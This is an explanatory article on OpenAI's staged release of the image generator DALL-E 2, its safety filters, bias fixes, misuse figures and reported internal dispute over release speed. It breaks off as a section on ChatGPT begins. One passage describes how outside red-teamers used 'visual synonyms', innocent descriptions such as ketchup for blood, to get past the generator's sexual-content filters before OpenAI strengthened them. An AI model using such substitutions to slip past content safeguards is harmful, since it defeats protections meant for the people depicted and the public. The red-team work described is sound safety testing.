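# OpenAI's internal dispute over releasing DALL-E 2 and its influence on the ChatGPT launch

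## OpenAI's teams and release practice before DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 is an artificial intelligence system that makes and edits images from a written description. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, announced it on 6 April 2022 and took almost six months to open it fully. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), access grew from 200 trusted users until, in September, anyone could sign up. Two months later, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to everyone at once. The journalist Karen Hao has since reported, chiefly in the book *Empire of AI* (2025), that OpenAI's product and safety staff disagreed over how fast to open DALL-E 2, and that an executive, Mira Murati, brokered a compromise. OpenAI faced much the same choice with ChatGPT about how much to learn from private testing and how much from public use.

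A user of DALL-E 2 types a phrase, such as "a shiba inu wearing a beret and a black turtleneck", and gets back a set of photorealistic pictures. The user can then edit a picture, for example by drawing a box around the beret and typing an instruction to make it red. Kahn (2022) reported in *Move over, Photoshop*, published in Fortune the day OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, that the first DALL-E, from early 2021, could produce only cartoonish images, often on a plain background.

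Much of the worry was about the new realism, because propagandists could use convincing pictures of things that never happened. Kahn also listed racist memes and pornography among the likely abuses. A less obvious problem is that a system trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures also learns their stereotypes, and may show a white man every time someone asks for a lawyer. OpenAI's measures to reduce harm included removing objectionable images from the training data, filtering what the system produced and having people review it. At first only screened testers could use the system, which OpenAI described as a research project and not a commercial product.

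### The nonprofit and the company inside it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, it stated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said its primary duty was to humanity. Because it feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. It also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, so employees could cite the Charter in favor of either releasing a product or waiting.

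In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and moved most of its employees into a new "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company had around 100 employees in three main areas: capabilities, safety and policy. OpenAI wrote that, for the time being, it would create the most value by working only on new technology and not on "commercial products".

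When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in the company's post on the deal (2019) that a product was the obvious way to cover costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI planned to license its technology instead, with Microsoft as preferred partner. But in June 2020 it began offering other businesses access to its language model GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) called this service its first commercial product when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September.

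### Applied, the safety staff and the Anthropic departure

Applied was the part of OpenAI that turned research into products and dealt with customers. According to Kahn, access to GPT-3 was still the company's only commercial product in April 2022. The safety staff, whom Hao calls the "Safety clan", worked on the risks of the models. Some dealt with spam and abusive text, and others with whether a future system might escape human control.

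Hao described the two groups in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *The Saga at OpenAI*, recorded in the week that OpenAI reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him. Hao said that some people joined to work on products, as they might at any Silicon Valley firm. Others joined because a nonprofit oversaw the company and could, if necessary, "slam the brakes on the commercialization". Hao added that the groups polarised rapidly as ChatGPT took off, so this account probably overstates the division in early 2022. During a boardroom crisis, people are also apt to remember old disagreements as deeper than they were.

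OpenAI had already split openly once. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues for a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Both sides were cordial in the announcement. The project became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao writes that Anthropic's founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. Amodei also objected that Altman was not open about the Microsoft deal and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to Amodei's notes, as reported by The New Yorker and summarised by Tech Brew, Amodei had argued for the Charter's promise to stop competing, and it was Amodei's top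 safety demand at the time of Microsoft's 2019 investment. Both accounts come years after the event, and by then Anthropic had built much of its reputation on the contrast with OpenAI. But OpenAI's own wording in 2020, "less on product development", is consistent with both.

New recruits replenished OpenAI's safety staff after the departures. Hao reports that concern about catastrophic AI risk was spreading fast in 2021, largely through effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and counts rogue AI among the gravest threats. By the estimates Hao cites, funding for AI safety research linked to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, compared with an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged members to take jobs at the laboratories that seemed most in need of watchdogs, including OpenAI. The recruits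 arrived just after some of the most senior critics of the company's commercial turn had left. Hao writes that distrust of Altman in these circles grew from that break onward.

The December 2020 announcement also made Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, as part of a reorganisation to bring research, product and safety closer together. Altman called safety "a key part of Mira's new role", so on paper her job covered both product and safety. She still held that post when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. She became chief technology officer a month later, on 5 May 2022, when Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, credited her with bringing research, product and safety together for the release of DALL-E.

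### Two precedents: GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had already tried two ways of holding back a model.

| Date | Model | Who could use what |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | Anyone: the smallest version, 124 million parameters |
| May 2019 | GPT-2 | Anyone: 355 million parameters. Selected partners: the two larger versions |
| August 2019 | GPT-2 | Anyone: 774 million parameters |
| November 2019 | GPT-2 | Anyone: the full version, 1.5 billion parameters |
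| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 | Developers and researchers in a private beta, through OpenAI's interface |
| 18 November 2021 | GPT-3 | Any developer in a supported country, through the same interface |

GPT-2 was a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, and it could write plausible paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but declined to release the full model, fearing that people would use it for fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It instead released a version with 8% as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Synced (2019) called the withholding an unusual step. OpenAI was not certain of the decision and described it as an experiment.

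OpenAI adopted the plan to publish progressively larger versions only in May, when it "revised its stance", as MIT Technology Review put it. It called the new approach staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the releases were spaced out to give time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI and its partners used the time between GPT-2's staged releases to study its risks. In its August 2019 update, OpenAI cited a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones from The New York Times. The result made OpenAI more cautious. But by then it had also spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, so withholding the model could be effective only for a limited time. By November the Cornell researchers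 had put the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in its notice of the final release (2019).

That last finding is hard to interpret. The fears may have been excessive, the delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may have written too badly to be worth using for spam. OpenAI did expect more misuse once such models became more reliable and coherent, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. People were still arguing in 2025 about what GPT-2 had proved.

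With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped publishing the model itself and instead offered an API (application programming interface), which let customers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's machines and receive text back. OpenAI's post introducing the API (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for research, smaller businesses could use a model too large for them to run, and OpenAI could cut off abusive customers, whereas nobody can recall a published model. For that last reason, the company felt it was "inherently safer" to use an API and "broaden access over time". Before an application went live, OpenAI reviewed who would use it and how risky and open-ended it was. It regarded applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt as especially easy to misuse.

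In November 2021, seventeen months after launching the GPT-3 API, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, saying that its progress on safeguards had made this possible. DALL-E 2 would go from selected testers to open sign-up in about a third of the time. But most people used GPT-3 through another company's application, which OpenAI had reviewed, whereas DALL-E 2 users typed their requests directly into OpenAI's own tool.

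### Learning from deployment as stated policy

"Iterative deployment" is OpenAI's name for releasing systems early and repeatedly, so that it can find problems in real use and fix them before releasing a system more widely or releasing a stronger one. OpenAI had this idea well before DALL-E 2. When it launched its API in 2020, it said that problems seen in real use would guide how it deployed future systems. In December 2020, Murati said that putting models into products "allows us to gain experience with safe deployment".

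OpenAI published its fullest statement on its release practice, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), on 3 March 2022, five weeks before the DALL-E 2 announcement. The company held that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. It called its approach "continuous iteration" at the time. It analysed risks before launch, partly with red teams (people who look for harmful behaviour in a system), then started with few users, piloted new uses, limited how much each customer could generate and reviewed incidents.

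The post gives a good example of such learning. OpenAI had expected GPT-3's main danger to be disinformation, especially in long articles, so it capped the length of the output. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. The company came to suspect that short posts, which amplify misleading material, were the bigger risk. It caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3, often in ways its risk assessments had not emphasized, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

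The eight authors included Miles Brundage, who had also worked on the GPT-2 announcement, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Altman and Murati both gave feedback. So when DALL-E 2 arrived, people who worked on risk, and not only Applied, had already endorsed, with conditions, the principle of learning from use. They warned that evaluating more powerful systems would often take longer and reduce profits, and noted that their lessons applied best to models behind an API.

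The general case for early release follows from the GPT-3 experience. Testers look for the harms they can imagine, so the public discovers others after release. It is better for a company to learn of these while the model is weak and has few users. A laboratory that never releases anything also gets no practice at releasing models safely and earns no money to fund its research.

The opposing view is that an organisation that expects to build dangerous AI should not behave like an ordinary start-up. Start-ups release products and fix what breaks, which is sensible when failures do little harm. According to its Charter, OpenAI was preparing for systems whose failures might do serious harm. On this view, a company forms habits on minor products, such as an image generator, and carries them over to major ones. These habits include how much testing it considers enough and whether it will delay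 a launch over a safety objection. Each popular release may also spur competitors on, which people in the field call acceleration risk, and bring closer the race that the Charter warned of.

Both arguments allow for releasing a model in stages, but they differ on how long each stage should last and what the company must know before it starts the next. Much of that depends on whether the harms show up in time. Spam shows up in a usage log within days, but a gradual loss of trust in photographs would not. In March 2022, OpenAI had little evidence about effects of that kind. Its internal studies of social impact, the authors wrote, had "often raised more questions than answers".

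## What OpenAI's own documents show about the DALL-E 2 release

OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2 in four steps, and changed its rules on pictures of faces twice along the way.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Rules | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | No commercial use; no sharing of realistic faces | To learn what the system could and could not do |
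| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week, from a waiting list | As before | Learning from real use; better filters |
| 21 June | As before | Users may share realistic faces of invented people | New blocks on public figures and uploaded faces |
| 20 July | Invitations to one million people over the coming weeks | Paid credits; commercial use allowed | Safety improvements made during the preview |
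| 19 September | As before | Users may upload and edit photographs of faces | Better detection of misuse; requests from users |
| 28 September | Anyone who signs up | No waiting list | Safety improvements learned from real use |

The timeline in OpenAI's September post now puts the preview in March, the 1,000 weekly users in April and the paid version in June, each a month earlier than in the company's dated announcements. An archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2022) gives April, May and July, which match the announcements. The current page also moves the first DALL-E from January 2021 to December 2020, so the most likely explanation is a website fault that made every entry before September a month too early.

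### Outside testers and the April preview

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to act as a red team, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first. OpenAI did so for six weeks before it began admitting people from the waiting list. Vox reported that about 400 people had access, but that included employees and board members, which probably explains why its figure is higher than OpenAI's 200.

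The testers also got past some of the safeguards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes "visual synonyms" that evaded DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit pictures. These are descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, as ketchup looks like blood. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it released the system. The paper, written by OpenAI employees, does not give the trick's success rate before or after the fix.

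Testing for bias before any commercial use was a change from GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to vetted businesses while scholars were still studying it. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Vox in 2021 that the company's strategy was to allow commercial use and research in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models".

The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022) described other precautions. OpenAI put a watermark in the corner of each picture and used crude filters to refuse some requests. The system would not draw "a pig with the head of a sheep", most likely because the words "pig" and "head" together triggered a filter against bullying.

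"This is not a product," Murati told the Times. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI planned to eventually offer DALL-E 2 as a tool for people such as graphic artists, so her remark applied only to the preview. Kahn noted in April that OpenAI's language research had often become commercial within about 18 months. DALL-E 2 became commercial in three and a half months.

Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, defended the preview to Vox, saying "there's a lot you can't predict". Vox's reporter doubted that this was reason enough, since researchers already knew about many of the problems that AI systems keep producing. Both points have some merit. OpenAI knew before the preview that DALL-E 2 drew lawyers as men and flight attendants as women, and had published those examples itself. But testing alone could not show what thousands of people would ask for.

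### Filtering the training data

OpenAI's first safeguard was to remove violent and sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data so that the model would not learn to produce them. According to its technical post on the data, OpenAI gathered a few hundred examples of each kind, trained classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) to recognise them, and had people label the difficult cases. It then ran the classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set them to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, even if they also removed many harmless ones, because adding data to a model later is easier than removing what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

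As a side effect, filtering the training data made a gender bias worse. Given the prompt "a ceo", a test model trained on unfiltered data generated more images of men than of women, while one trained on filtered data generated almost only men. The filters had cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and captions containing "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original pictures sexualised women more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might also be biased.

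To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had made rarer. It trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the full dataset or the filtered one. If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset, similar pictures were four times as common there as in the filtered set (0.8 divided by 0.2), so the picture got a weight of four. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within about 1% of their original values.

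The correction could only undo the harm done by the filters. The original dataset already favoured male chief executives, so the reweighted one did too.

OpenAI also found that earlier models sometimes reproduced pictures from their training data, which raised copyright and privacy questions. It prompted a model with 50,000 captions from the dataset and found a few hundred copies, nearly all of simple graphics that had many near-duplicates in the data. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. OpenAI then repeated the test with a model trained on the reduced dataset and found no copies. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

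### The July change to who appears in pictures

OpenAI addressed the remaining bias in July, as it prepared to admit many more people. It changed DALL-E 2 to show a more varied set of people when a user described a person, such as a "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. OpenAI reported in its post that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Early users had helped by flagging biased images, so in this case the preview did what OpenAI said it was for.

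The "12 times" figure is harder to judge because OpenAI did not publish the two rates behind it. The rate could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%. The old rate must have been at most about 8%, since the new one cannot exceed 100%.

OpenAI said only that it applied the technique "at the system level". Researchers who experimented with DALL-E 2 noticed that it seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to people's prompts without telling them, according to a news report listed by the AI Incident Database. If so, OpenAI had changed the prompts but not the model's own associations. That approach is quick to implement and adjust, but it affects only prompts that the system recognises as describing a person.

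### How much misuse the May figures show

On 18 May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gave the first numbers on misuse. Users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of "downloaded or publicly shared images" as possible violations of its content policy, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flags. OpenAI closed the user's account for each confirmed violation.

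The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* converted these rates into 450 violations out of 3 million images, since 0.05% of 3 million is 1,500 flags and 30% of 1,500 is 450. But the 0.05% applies only to images that users downloaded or shared, and Jang did not say how many there were. If users downloaded or shared one image in ten, the same rates would give at most 150 flags and about 45 confirmed violations. The number of confirmed violations would reach 450 only if users had downloaded or shared every image they made.

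By late September, users were making 2 million images a day, about 28 times the average over the first six weeks. At the May rates, reviewers would have had to check up to 1,000 flags a day and would have confirmed up to 300 violations, again assuming that users kept every image. The actual rates may have been quite different by then. OpenAI did not update them when it announced the July and September expansions, which let in most of the users.

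A low flag rate may mean that few people broke the rules, or that the filters missed many who did. To find out which, OpenAI would have had to check a random sample of unflagged images by hand. The rate also leaves out requests that the system refused and harms that broke no rule, such as repeatedly depicting chief executives as men. OpenAI had also picked the first users because it trusted them, so they were a poor guide to how a million strangers would behave.

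### Realistic faces

During the preview, DALL-E 2 could make convincing faces. OpenAI asked early users not to share them and to report problematic ones, and Jang wrote that the company believed this had been effective in limiting harm. This approach depends on users' cooperation, which is easier to get from a few hundred selected people than from the public.

On 21 June, OpenAI told users by email that they could now share realistic faces of people who do not exist. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quoted the email, in which OpenAI attributed the change to "two new safety measures". The system now refused to depict any public figure, where before it had blocked only politicians. It also rejected uploaded photographs of faces, so users could no longer ask for variations on them.

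The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) pointed out that a fake photograph of children in a war zone can mislead people even if nobody in it is famous or real. OpenAI's rule against deception probably covered such a picture, but neither of the new blocks would have stopped it.

Three months later, on 19 September, OpenAI withdrew one of the two measures and told users that they could upload and edit photographs with faces again. The message, quoted in Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022), mentioned a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL-E to help patients picture their results, and people who wanted to try out hairstyles. OpenAI said it had built new techniques to detect and respond to misuse, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022). Detecting misuse is harder than blocking every photograph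 with a face, because the system has to tell a family picture from an attempted fake instead of just finding the face.

### The faster opening and the rival generators

On 20 July, OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people within weeks. At 1,000 people a week, this would have taken about 19 years. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one request, which usually returned four pictures. Users could also sell their pictures, including those made during the preview, when OpenAI had not allowed commercial use.

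OpenAI justified the step by citing improvements it had made during the preview: the blocks on faces, more accurate filters, the diversity technique and continued monitoring. In its September timeline, it added a more practical reason, that pricing "enabled onboarding over 1 million users". Every picture takes computing time, so charging users made a large release easier to afford, regardless of the safeguards.

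Competitors were opening their own image generators that summer. Midjourney, a small San Francisco company, opened its service to everyone around 12 July, a week before OpenAI's announcement. But in a message quoted by Vice, its founder, David Holz, promised to try this only "for the next 24 hours". The Decoder's *Midjourney* reported that the lasting open version came in the week after OpenAI's announcement. It cost $10 a month for 200 requests, or 5 cents each, compared with 13 cents for DALL-E 2.

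Stable Diffusion, from the start-up Stability AI, was a more radical competitor. The company gave it to about 1,000 researchers in August, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that it lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) explained that after the public release on 22 August, people could download the whole model and run it on their own computers if they had a good enough graphics card. Stability AI could not cut off someone who misused a downloaded copy.

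These dates make it unlikely that a rival's launch prompted the July opening. Midjourney's trial came only about eight days earlier, very little time to prepare a payment system and a million invitations, and The Decoder had written after Jang's May update that a larger rollout was expected that summer. Competition more plausibly influenced the September steps. OpenAI allowed face uploads four weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release and dropped the waiting list five weeks after it. In covering the end of the waiting list, VentureBeat noted the growing number of more accessible generators, while OpenAI credited better safety systems.

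Brundage had already told Vox in the spring that some OpenAI researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 because they could see competitors "catching up". In its document on DALL-E 2's risks, which Vox quoted, OpenAI also warned that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in the technology. Google and Meta revealed similar systems soon after April, according to a news article republished by Automation Alley. Both had already been developing them, so DALL-E 2 may have affected the timing of their announcements more than the systems themselves.

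The sequence of releases is consistent with growing confidence, since OpenAI added safeguards before each large step and had some evidence that its early users behaved well. It is also consistent with competitive pressure, since the biggest relaxations came as people gained other ways to make such pictures. The two motives could have reinforced each other. Once anyone could download an unfiltered generator, restricting access to DALL-E 2 prevented less harm, so both cautious and competitive employees could have favoured opening it in September. Independent copies of GPT-2 had similarly weakened the case for withholding that model.

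Comparing each expansion of access with a standard set beforehand, such as a maximum rate of confirmed violations, could separate the two motives, but OpenAI set no such standard in its public announcements. In May it promised to admit people faster as "we learn more and gain confidence in our safety system", which left the company free to decide how much confidence was enough.

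## What later accounts report about the internal dispute

OpenAI publicly explained each expansion of access to DALL-E 2 by citing what it had learned and the safeguards it had added. Karen Hao reports in chapter 10 of *Empire of AI*, *Gods and Demons*, that employees were meanwhile arguing over whether the company should release the system so soon. A summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki describes both sides' positions and the settlement they reached.

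### The case for release and the case for delay

In Hao's account, Applied wanted to release DALL-E 2 because OpenAI needed real use to learn about harms and had to stay relevant in a fast-moving industry. Unlike GPT-3, DALL-E 2 also let OpenAI try dealing with the public directly, without Microsoft or a business customer in between.

The safety staff appealed to the Charter, arguing that a company preparing for AGI could not behave like a normal start-up. An image generator was far from AGI, so their objection was more about how OpenAI made decisions than about DALL-E 2, and OpenAI could not fully address it with better filters.

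Olson (2024), in *Hello, ChatGPT*, a chapter of the book *Supremacy*, reports that some employees were uneasy about how fast OpenAI was releasing a tool that could make fake photographs. Olson also cites an unnamed person who had worked on safety testing and told Wired that OpenAI seemed to be showing off the technology, although "there's so much room for harm right now". Olson calls this person a member of the company's team, which could mean an employee or someone on the outside red team.

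Hao attributes part of Applied's advantage to the evidence each side could offer. Applied could point to user growth, engagement, revenue and wins over competitors. The safety staff had few stable measures and often had to defend a delay by describing harms that had not happened yet, which colleagues could dismiss as speculation.

This imbalance would arise at almost any company. A launch produces numbers quickly. OpenAI signed up a million DALL-E users in two and a half months, according to MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI is changing everything* (2023). But the harm a delay prevents can't be counted, so the delay looks unnecessary. Each release that passes without an obvious disaster also makes the next warning less persuasive. Olson likens the full opening of DALL-E 2 to OpenAI's earlier verdict on GPT-2, which she paraphrases as "Whew, that was fine". The low flag rate that OpenAI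 published in May 2022 also supported moving faster.

Applied could fairly complain that anyone can imagine a harm that would justify waiting. No one can answer such an objection to release unless the person raising it also says what evidence would end the wait.

### Altman's reassurances and Murati's compromise

Sam Altman reportedly encouraged both sides, telling safety-minded staff that OpenAI was not investing enough in caution and urging the product teams to keep moving. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that many people were unsure which side Altman was on, because he had seemed sympathetic to each at different times. The more charitable among them thought he had "the tough job of representing all of the different perspectives within his company".

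The two messages do not strictly contradict each other, since a chief executive can believe both that safety work needs more money and that a product should be released on time. The safety staff would have had more reason to feel misled if they thought Altman was promising a slower release. Olson writes that he wanted as many people as possible to try DALL-E 2, and that he had spent years telling start-ups to release early versions of their products and learn from users' responses.

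According to Hao, Mira Murati, who then led research, product and partnerships, found terms that both sides could accept: OpenAI would release DALL-E 2 as a research preview with restrictions.

The label gave the safety staff a justification for limits that would have seemed odd in a finished product. OpenAI could choose who got access, forbid users to sell their pictures and ask them not to share realistic faces. It could also change the rules without breaking commitments to paying customers. Applied got public excitement, a waiting list and a record of what people wanted to make. The label also made the release look less commercial, which was useful to a company that a nonprofit still controlled.

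The preview did less to address the safety staff's larger concerns. It did little to reduce acceleration risk, because even a preview for a few hundred people shows competitors what the technology can do. Calling the release a preview also did not settle when the preview should end. OpenAI began charging for DALL-E 2 after three and a half months, and Pedro Doria's wiki describes the compromise as a temporary truce.

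Altman's notice of Murati's promotion supports part of this story. He wrote it a month into the preview, three years before Hao's book came out, and credited Murati with bringing the teams together for the DALL-E release, the same role Hao gives her. Promotion notices are usually flattering, though, and a manager can bring together teams that were never at odds.

### Which release was "low-key"

According to Pedro Doria's wiki, the compromise was to release DALL-E 2 as a "low-key research preview". There is much better evidence that people at OpenAI used this phrase about ChatGPT. Olson writes that OpenAI's leaders used it in November 2022 to assure staff that the chatbot would not be a product launch. Hao and Charlie Warzel, also writing about ChatGPT, reported in The Atlantic a year later that the phrase became an instant meme inside OpenAI and that employees put it on laptop stickers (quoted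 in Willison, 2023).

Jang publicly called DALL-E 2 a "research preview", without "low-key", in the title of the May 2022 update. Executives may have used "low-key research preview" in private for both releases, or the summary may have applied ChatGPT's slogan to DALL-E 2. "Low-key" would have been an odd description of DALL-E 2, since Fortune covered it on the day OpenAI announced it and, as Olson notes, it was trending on Twitter within days.

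The uncertainty matters little for the dispute, because the restrictions and the "research preview" label are both on record. It matters more for the ChatGPT launch, because if OpenAI used the same slogan for both releases, that would be direct evidence that it copied its DALL-E 2 approach.

### The argument over sexual images

Hao also reports fights over the sexual images in DALL-E's training data. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, the book describes a pattern in which OpenAI often kept problematic data and then tried to control the results with filters, moderation systems and human reviewers. This made the model more flexible and easier to sell, but it put the burden on contractors and left the underlying weakness in place. Hao links these choices to disturbing images that people later got from Microsoft's DALL-E-based tools.

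That pattern does not fit DALL-E 2 well, since OpenAI had filtered out sexual images before training it. It fits DALL-E 3, its 2023 successor, much better. In *AI*, a set of reading notes on Hao's book, Hoolboom (2025) places the problem in the development of DALL-E 3. Hoolboom writes that there was so much pornography on the internet that removing it shrank the training dataset and made the model worse.

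OpenAI did filter out some sexual images for DALL-E 3, so the argument was probably about how strict the filter should be. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI's document on that model's risks, lists bias in the original images and in the classifier as likely reasons why women were over-represented in the sexual content that the filters caught. OpenAI had suspected the same causes with DALL-E 2.

A milder form of the same problem had come up with DALL-E 2. Researchers had tried to remove every overly sexualised picture of a woman they could find. Olson quotes Murati as saying that this cut the number of women in the dataset "by quite a lot". Olson adds that Murati did not say by how much, but OpenAI's technical post reported a 14% drop in captions containing "woman". "We had to make adjustments because we don't want to lobotomize the model," Murati said. The reweighting OpenAI described did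 not require putting sexual images back.

Murati's remarks are good evidence of a tradeoff between filtering and quality in 2022, but they are not evidence of a fight over whether to keep pornography in DALL-E 2. That fight most likely came later and should not be counted as part of the dispute over DALL-E 2's release.

### Altman's "no debate"

Altman gave a very different impression of DALL-E 2's origins in the MIT Technology Review article, first published in December 2022. He said OpenAI usually built something and then had to use it for a while to work out what it was for, but this time it was clear at once that "this was the product". "There was no debate," Altman said. "We never even had a meeting about it."

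Altman was talking about an earlier decision than the one in Hao's account, so both can be true despite the apparent contradiction. The passage describes a small team in late 2021 that had built a new version of DALL-E and had to figure out what to do with it. The dispute Hao reports was about how soon to release the system and on what terms. People could easily have agreed that an image generator would make a good product and then argued about who should get it first.

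Altman's version is also hard to reconcile with Murati's remark in April 2022 that DALL-E 2 was not a product. If Altman remembered correctly, the people working on DALL-E 2 had thought of it as one for months. Murati could still have been right about the preview, which was free and barred commercial use. But Altman's recollection supports the view that the research label described the terms of access more than OpenAI's plans for the system.

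It may also help explain why people remember the period so differently. The article says "everyone involved" saw the model's promise, and the people involved at that stage were those tinkering with it. If they settled on a product without a meeting, safety staff outside the team may have had no chance to object until the release was already being planned. That is a guess, but it would account for Altman remembering no debate and the safety staff remembering a long one. Successes also tend to look obvious afterwards, and by December 2022 Altman was looking back on one. He called DALL-E "the first AI technology that has caught fire with regular people".

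### How well other evidence supports Hao

Hao's book draws on some 300 interviews, along with correspondence, Slack messages and other documents. The documents strengthen the account because later events could not have influenced a message written in April 2022. But where Hao relies on unnamed people, readers cannot tell how many of them described Murati's compromise, or whether they came from Applied, the safety staff or both. Altman has publicly criticised the book, and OpenAI declined to cooperate with it, so it may present the executives' side less fully.

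Hao saw OpenAI from the inside in 2019, but for 2022 she had to rely on what other people told or showed her. Even her 2019 access was restricted. In an interview reposted in Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026), she recalled that chaperones accompanied her everywhere and that OpenAI warned employees on Slack against speaking to her beyond "sanctioned conversations". Her book also argues that AI companies behave like empires, and an episode in which commercial interests override caution fits that thesis. In November 2025 she acknowledged that the book had overstated the water use of a data centre in Chile by a factor of 1,000 because of a unit conversion error. That error doesn't affect the interviews about DALL-E 2, but it is a reason to want a second source.

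Hindsight is a bigger problem. By the time the book appeared, ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, and the dispute over speed had continued through several more products. Fortune (2024) reported that pressure to launch GPT-4o and o1 was straining the research and safety teams. People who lived through this could easily have come to see DALL-E 2 as the start of the dispute, whether or not they saw it that way in 2022.

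Olson's book, published a year before Hao's, supports the general picture of unease about speed. Its account of DALL-E 2 does not mention a compromise by Murati and is imprecise about some details. For example, it describes the first step of the rollout as a waiting list of about a million people, omitting the two months in which OpenAI admitted at most 1,000 people a week.

Reporting on other episodes makes Altman's reported behaviour over DALL-E 2 more believable. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, covers the complaints that preceded his dismissal. According to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), Murati told the board that Altman's management style had caused years of dysfunction, and that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman went around her to Altman. Board members also found that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for enhancements to GPT-4.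 An executive who did that might well have told two camps different things about DALL-E 2. However, *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, on Pedro Doria's wiki, notes that the board's concerns were mainly about governance and power rather than AI safety in the abstract, so these complaints are better evidence of how Altman managed people than of how fast OpenAI should release its models.

The New Yorker's April 2026 reporting on Dario Amodei's notes also concerns an earlier fight, over Microsoft's 2019 investment. The trial in Musk v. Altman that spring brought out memos, emails and text messages about OpenAI's origins. Hao told her interviewer that it was "good to see lots of what I had discovered being laid out". That is some reason to trust her reporting on the founding years, but does not confirm what she wrote about 2022.

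The most useful support comes from people who spoke while the release was under way. Altman praised Murati, a safety tester made a remark to Wired whose "right now" suggests that the person was speaking at the time, and Miles Brundage told Vox that some researchers were excited to get DALL-E 2 out because others were catching up. None of the three had OpenAI's later history in mind. Their comments establish that some insiders were in a hurry and that at least one tester was unhappy about it, but not what Altman told each side in private. Brundage was describing researchers, not Applied, so the wish to release quickly was not confined to commercial staff.

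## How the DALL-E 2 experience bore on ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine weeks after it dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list. ChatGPT had no waiting list, so anyone could sign up for free, type a question or request, and keep asking for changes to the answer.

### How OpenAI came to release a chatbot

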